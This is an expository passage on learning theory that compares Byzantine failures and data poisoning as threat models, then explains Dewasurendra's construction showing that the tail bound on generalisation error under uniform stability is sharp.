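An "intrinsic" difference between threat models can mean a difference in the worst possible harm or in the harm an efficient attacker can achieve. Suppose the worst case is 40% error under both Byzantine failures and data poisoning, but no efficient poisoner can find an attack that exceeds 25%. The two threat models are equally harmful if attackers have unlimited computation, yet better attack research would never close the 15-point gap. This is a realistic concern because a Byzantine worker can send a harmful vector directly, while a poisoner has to search for data that produce it, a problem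 known as gradient inversion.

Boudou and colleagues proved a stability gap between Byzantine attacks and poisoning that holds whether or not the attackers' computing power is limited. Their Byzantine attackers compute their message from a short formula, and the limit on poisoning covers all poisoners.

### From a stability bound to an error that occurs

An upper bound does not show that an error ever occurs, so Boudou and colleagues had to construct special data on which instability leads to generalisation error. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) shows how hard a matching lower bound can be to prove, even without an attacker.

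The earlier stability results limit the average generalisation error. Dewasurendra's paper is about unlucky training sets. Suppose a learner is ε-uniformly stable, its loss lies between 0 and ℓ, and it has n training examples. Thanh Nguyen-Cung and Binh Nguyen proved in 2026 that, apart from a share e^(−p) of training sets, the generalisation error is at most of the order of

εp + ℓ√(p/n)

The first term comes from instability, and the second is ordinary sampling error. Nobody knew whether a real learner could have errors as large as the first term. A 2020 construction by Olivier Bousquet and co-authors produced errors that large, but only with functions whose values grow with n, which cannot be the losses of a learner with a fixed maximum loss. Another construction, by Qinghua Liu and Zhou Lu, kept the loss bounded but did not cover rare events.

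The obvious example fails for a similar reason. Let each training example carry a random sign, 1 or −1, and let T be the sum of the signs. The learner makes its prediction depend on a new example's sign with strength εT. The sign helps on the training data, where one value is more common, but not on new data, so the generalisation error is εT²/n. With probability around e^(−p), T is about √(np), so the error is about εp, as desired.

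But the strength is then ε√(np). With 10,000 examples, ε = 0.01 and p = 9, the strength is 3, although the loss may not exceed 1. Reducing the strength to the permitted range removes the effect in exactly the cases where εp is larger than the sampling error.

Dewasurendra replaces the single sign with a huge number of independent ones. In any training set, most of them are split almost evenly, but with so many signs, some are always lopsided. Very rarely, one is lopsided enough to have the value 1 in 62.5% of the examples. The learner's response to a sign is zero until the sign comes close to this threshold, then grows gradually, so that replacing one example changes the response by at most ε. The response is also capped in proportion to εp. The loss depends only on the largest responses, so it stays within its range however many signs there are.

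When one sign crosses the threshold, the learner relies on a pattern that exists only in its training data, and the generalisation error is of order εp. Groups of signs with different caps let a single learner produce the right error at every level of rarity, up to p proportional to n. The proof must also establish stability for every pair of neighbouring data sets, even those that almost never occur.

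The learner is highly artificial. It needs at least e^(n/64) signs, which is more than 10⁶⁷ for 10,000 examples. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026), which gives another construction with the same tail, allows up to 2ⁿ different examples and sets no limit on the algorithm's computation. The lower and upper bounds also match only up to a constant. For very rare events, Dewasurendra's proof guarantees about a thousandth of εp, while the upper bound has a constant of at least 33.

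The result establishes what uniform stability alone can guarantee. Dewasurendra notes that a particular training method could do better, for example because its loss is convex or its data have few dimensions. The construction therefore does not show that gradient descent with SMEA, which is one particular method, has errors this large. Boudou and colleagues' separation concerns average generalisation error, so it leaves open how Byzantine failures and data poisoning compare on the unluckiest training sets.
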